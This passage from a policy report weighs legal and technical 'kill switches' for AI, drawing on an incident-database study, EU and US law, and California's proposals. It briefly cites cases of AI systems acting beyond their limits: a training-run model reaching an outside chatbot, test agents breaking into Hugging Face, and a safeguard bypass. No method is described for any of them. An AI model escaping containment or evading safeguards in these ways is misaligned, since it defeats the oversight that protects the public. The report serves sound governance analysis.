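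Faster reporting would help, but the state could still learn of an incident too late to stop it. California's panel recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The September training run ended less than three hours after the model first reached the outside chatbot. A state order is more useful when a developer knows about a continuing danger and refuses to act.

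Each of the four could have the authority to stop what it controls without the others' consent. This reduces the risk that nobody acts but increases the number of false stops. If each wrongly stops a given job 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the job stops unnecessarily almost 4% of the time.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied reported cases of AI harm in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. He had 1,400 incidents coded and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. He didn't count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete.

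| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| Someone could have stopped it, but nobody did | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 |
| A stop would have required technology that was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. In 632 of these, no stop was available, and in four out of five of those cases, what was missing was a legal element. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it.

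Institutions caused most of the 241 stops. Technical cut-offs inside the system account for only 32. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, account for 76, more than any other mechanism. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts.

These figures depend on many judgements about what someone could have done. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code each incident independently. They agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Two coders can often agree by chance when most cases fall into one category, so researchers also use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez notes that kappa tends to understate agreement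 when data are this lopsided.

He resolved disagreements using a procedure that he fixed after seeing the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying it to the whole set. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Because he chose hard cases, the overall error rate may be much lower than one in five, but the changes show that two models can make the same mistake.

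The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain. There is no figure for how well the coders agreed on it, and Perez's rules counted deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, even though platforms have no reliable way to screen for them in advance. Reclassifying more than 190 of the 506 legal gaps as technical would make technical gaps the majority. Harms from false or misleading information account for 236 of the 506, so the deepfake rule could greatly affect the split.

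The result is reversed for agentic systems. Among 35 incidents where no stop was available, the gap was technical in 30 and legal in five. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The study is therefore good evidence that nobody has clear authority over many harmful uses of AI, but it provides little evidence about agents like the freight company's.

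The 80% also can't be used as a failure rate for stops, because the database is unlikely to include incidents in which an engineer quietly halted a system before it did any harm.

### What the law requires

Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping. The best known is the stop-button requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents certain risks. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence they need and when the system may restart.

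These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. They may never apply to the freight company's agent, because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Separate rules cover the underlying models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model.

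In the United States, no AI-specific law gives the federal government power to halt a running system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would grant that power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

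TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers for a stop order, which include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The threshold of deaths or damage allows an order only after the harm, so preventing a disaster would depend on how officials interpret "loss of control". The bill also excludes structured testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, but the bill would still cover such a breach if the exclusion applied only to behaviour inside the test environment.

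Penalties under a proposed House bill could reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A developer whose model earns $50 million a day would lose less from one fine than from a one-day shutdown, so it matters whether each day of defiance counts as a new violation. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

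In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to shut them down fully and promptly. His executive order of September 2026 returned to the idea but didn't require anyone to install a switch. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. It also sped up two new laws on independent assessment of AI systems and the registration of AI auditors.

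The resulting report proposes that developers show they can shut down their models, and that the state be able to order a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court.

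OpenAI's staff must pause a run if they can't rule out a problem, while California would have to show that a problem exists before ordering a stop. The difference is reasonable because pausing a training run affects one company, whereas withdrawing a model affects everyone who uses it. Under its standard, however, the state could not order many of the pauses that OpenAI's rule requires.

California doesn't have this power yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that in late November Newsom asked lawmakers to pass draft legislation before he leaves office. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026.

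### When a company obeys only in part

The recipient of a legal order may not control everything the order is meant to stop. For example, a developer that has published its model's weights can shut down its own service but not the copies that other people run.

Deletion orders raise a similar problem. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete models it had trained on its users' biometric data. Perez explains that the proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement, because an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy of a model remains.

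A company can also follow the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. When a US court required Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and showed users a warning screen. The court held it in contempt. Similarly, a developer ordered to "suspend" an AI model could close its public website but continue to serve business customers. The order should therefore state the required result, such as no further output to anyone, and let an inspector check it where it takes effect.

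### Objections to a mandated switch

Critics fear that officials would use a shutdown power for political ends. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic gives some grounds for this fear. The government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass.

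Lieu draws the opposite lesson from the same episode. He argues that the government already had the power to force a shutdown but had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" that had no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. This is a good argument for writing the rules down, but an administration that found a new law's safeguards inconvenient could still use export controls unless Congress also restricted those.

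Another objection is that the switch would itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* makes this case in its title. An attacker who gained control of a central switch could shut down models that hospitals and power companies rely on. The risk would be greatest if a government office had a switch that could shut down every developer's models.

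Under the federal bill, officials order the developer to act, so an attacker would have to forge an order and get the developer to accept it. A developer could require two officials to confirm each order through separate channels. This might take several minutes, which is short compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had to comply in June, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Developers would still need to protect their own switches, but they need to do that whether or not the law requires a switch.

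Even a justified order could do serious harm to people who depend on the model. Both the federal bill and California's proposal allow measures short of a full shutdown, but a developer can use them only if its controls are selective enough. In June, Anthropic's controls were not, and everyone lost access because of an order about foreign nationals. A law could require developers to build more selective controls before an emergency. Organisations such as hospitals would also need a way to work without the model, as they already do for ordinary outages.

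The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer worries that mandated switches would create a false baseline of safety. A developer could install the required switch, describe its model as safe and neglect other safeguards. Requiring a demonstration, as California's panel recommends, partly addresses this worry because a developer can fail one. But even a good switch cannot prevent harm done before anyone presses it. Thierer's worry would be justified if companies with a certified switch began to spend less on monitoring and containment than similar companies without one.

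### Evidence that outside authority helps

Perez found that stops were more common for agentic systems (32% of incidents) than for non-agentic ones (18%). This might be partly because two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, and outside regulators already have power over some physical systems. In 2021, for example, California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. But agentic systems may also be more dangerous, which would give everyone more reason to stop them.

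Testing a developer's staff and an outside panel on the same past alerts would be more informative. Suppose the developer has 200 old alerts whose causes it now knows, of which 20 were real problems and 180 were false alarms. It shows both groups only the evidence available at the time. The staff would have ordered a stop for 12 of the real problems and 10 of the false alarms, and the panel for 16 and 30. The panel would catch four more real problems but order 20 more false stops, so giving it authority is an improvement only if missing a real problem does more than five times as much harm as a false stop.

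Researchers could also examine the 340 incidents in which someone could have stopped the system but didn't. If outside authority works, such cases should make up a smaller share of incidents after a law takes effect. Stricter reporting rules would complicate the comparison by adding incidents that companies used to keep quiet, so researchers would have to compare incidents of the same kind and severity.

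A state should test the speed of a stop separately. It could send developers unannounced practice orders to stop harmless jobs, and record when officials received the evidence, when they gave the order and when the model's output ended. If officials took two days to decide and the developer took two minutes to comply, a faster switch would hardly help. The state could save more time by letting someone closer to the system order a temporary stop while officials review the evidence.
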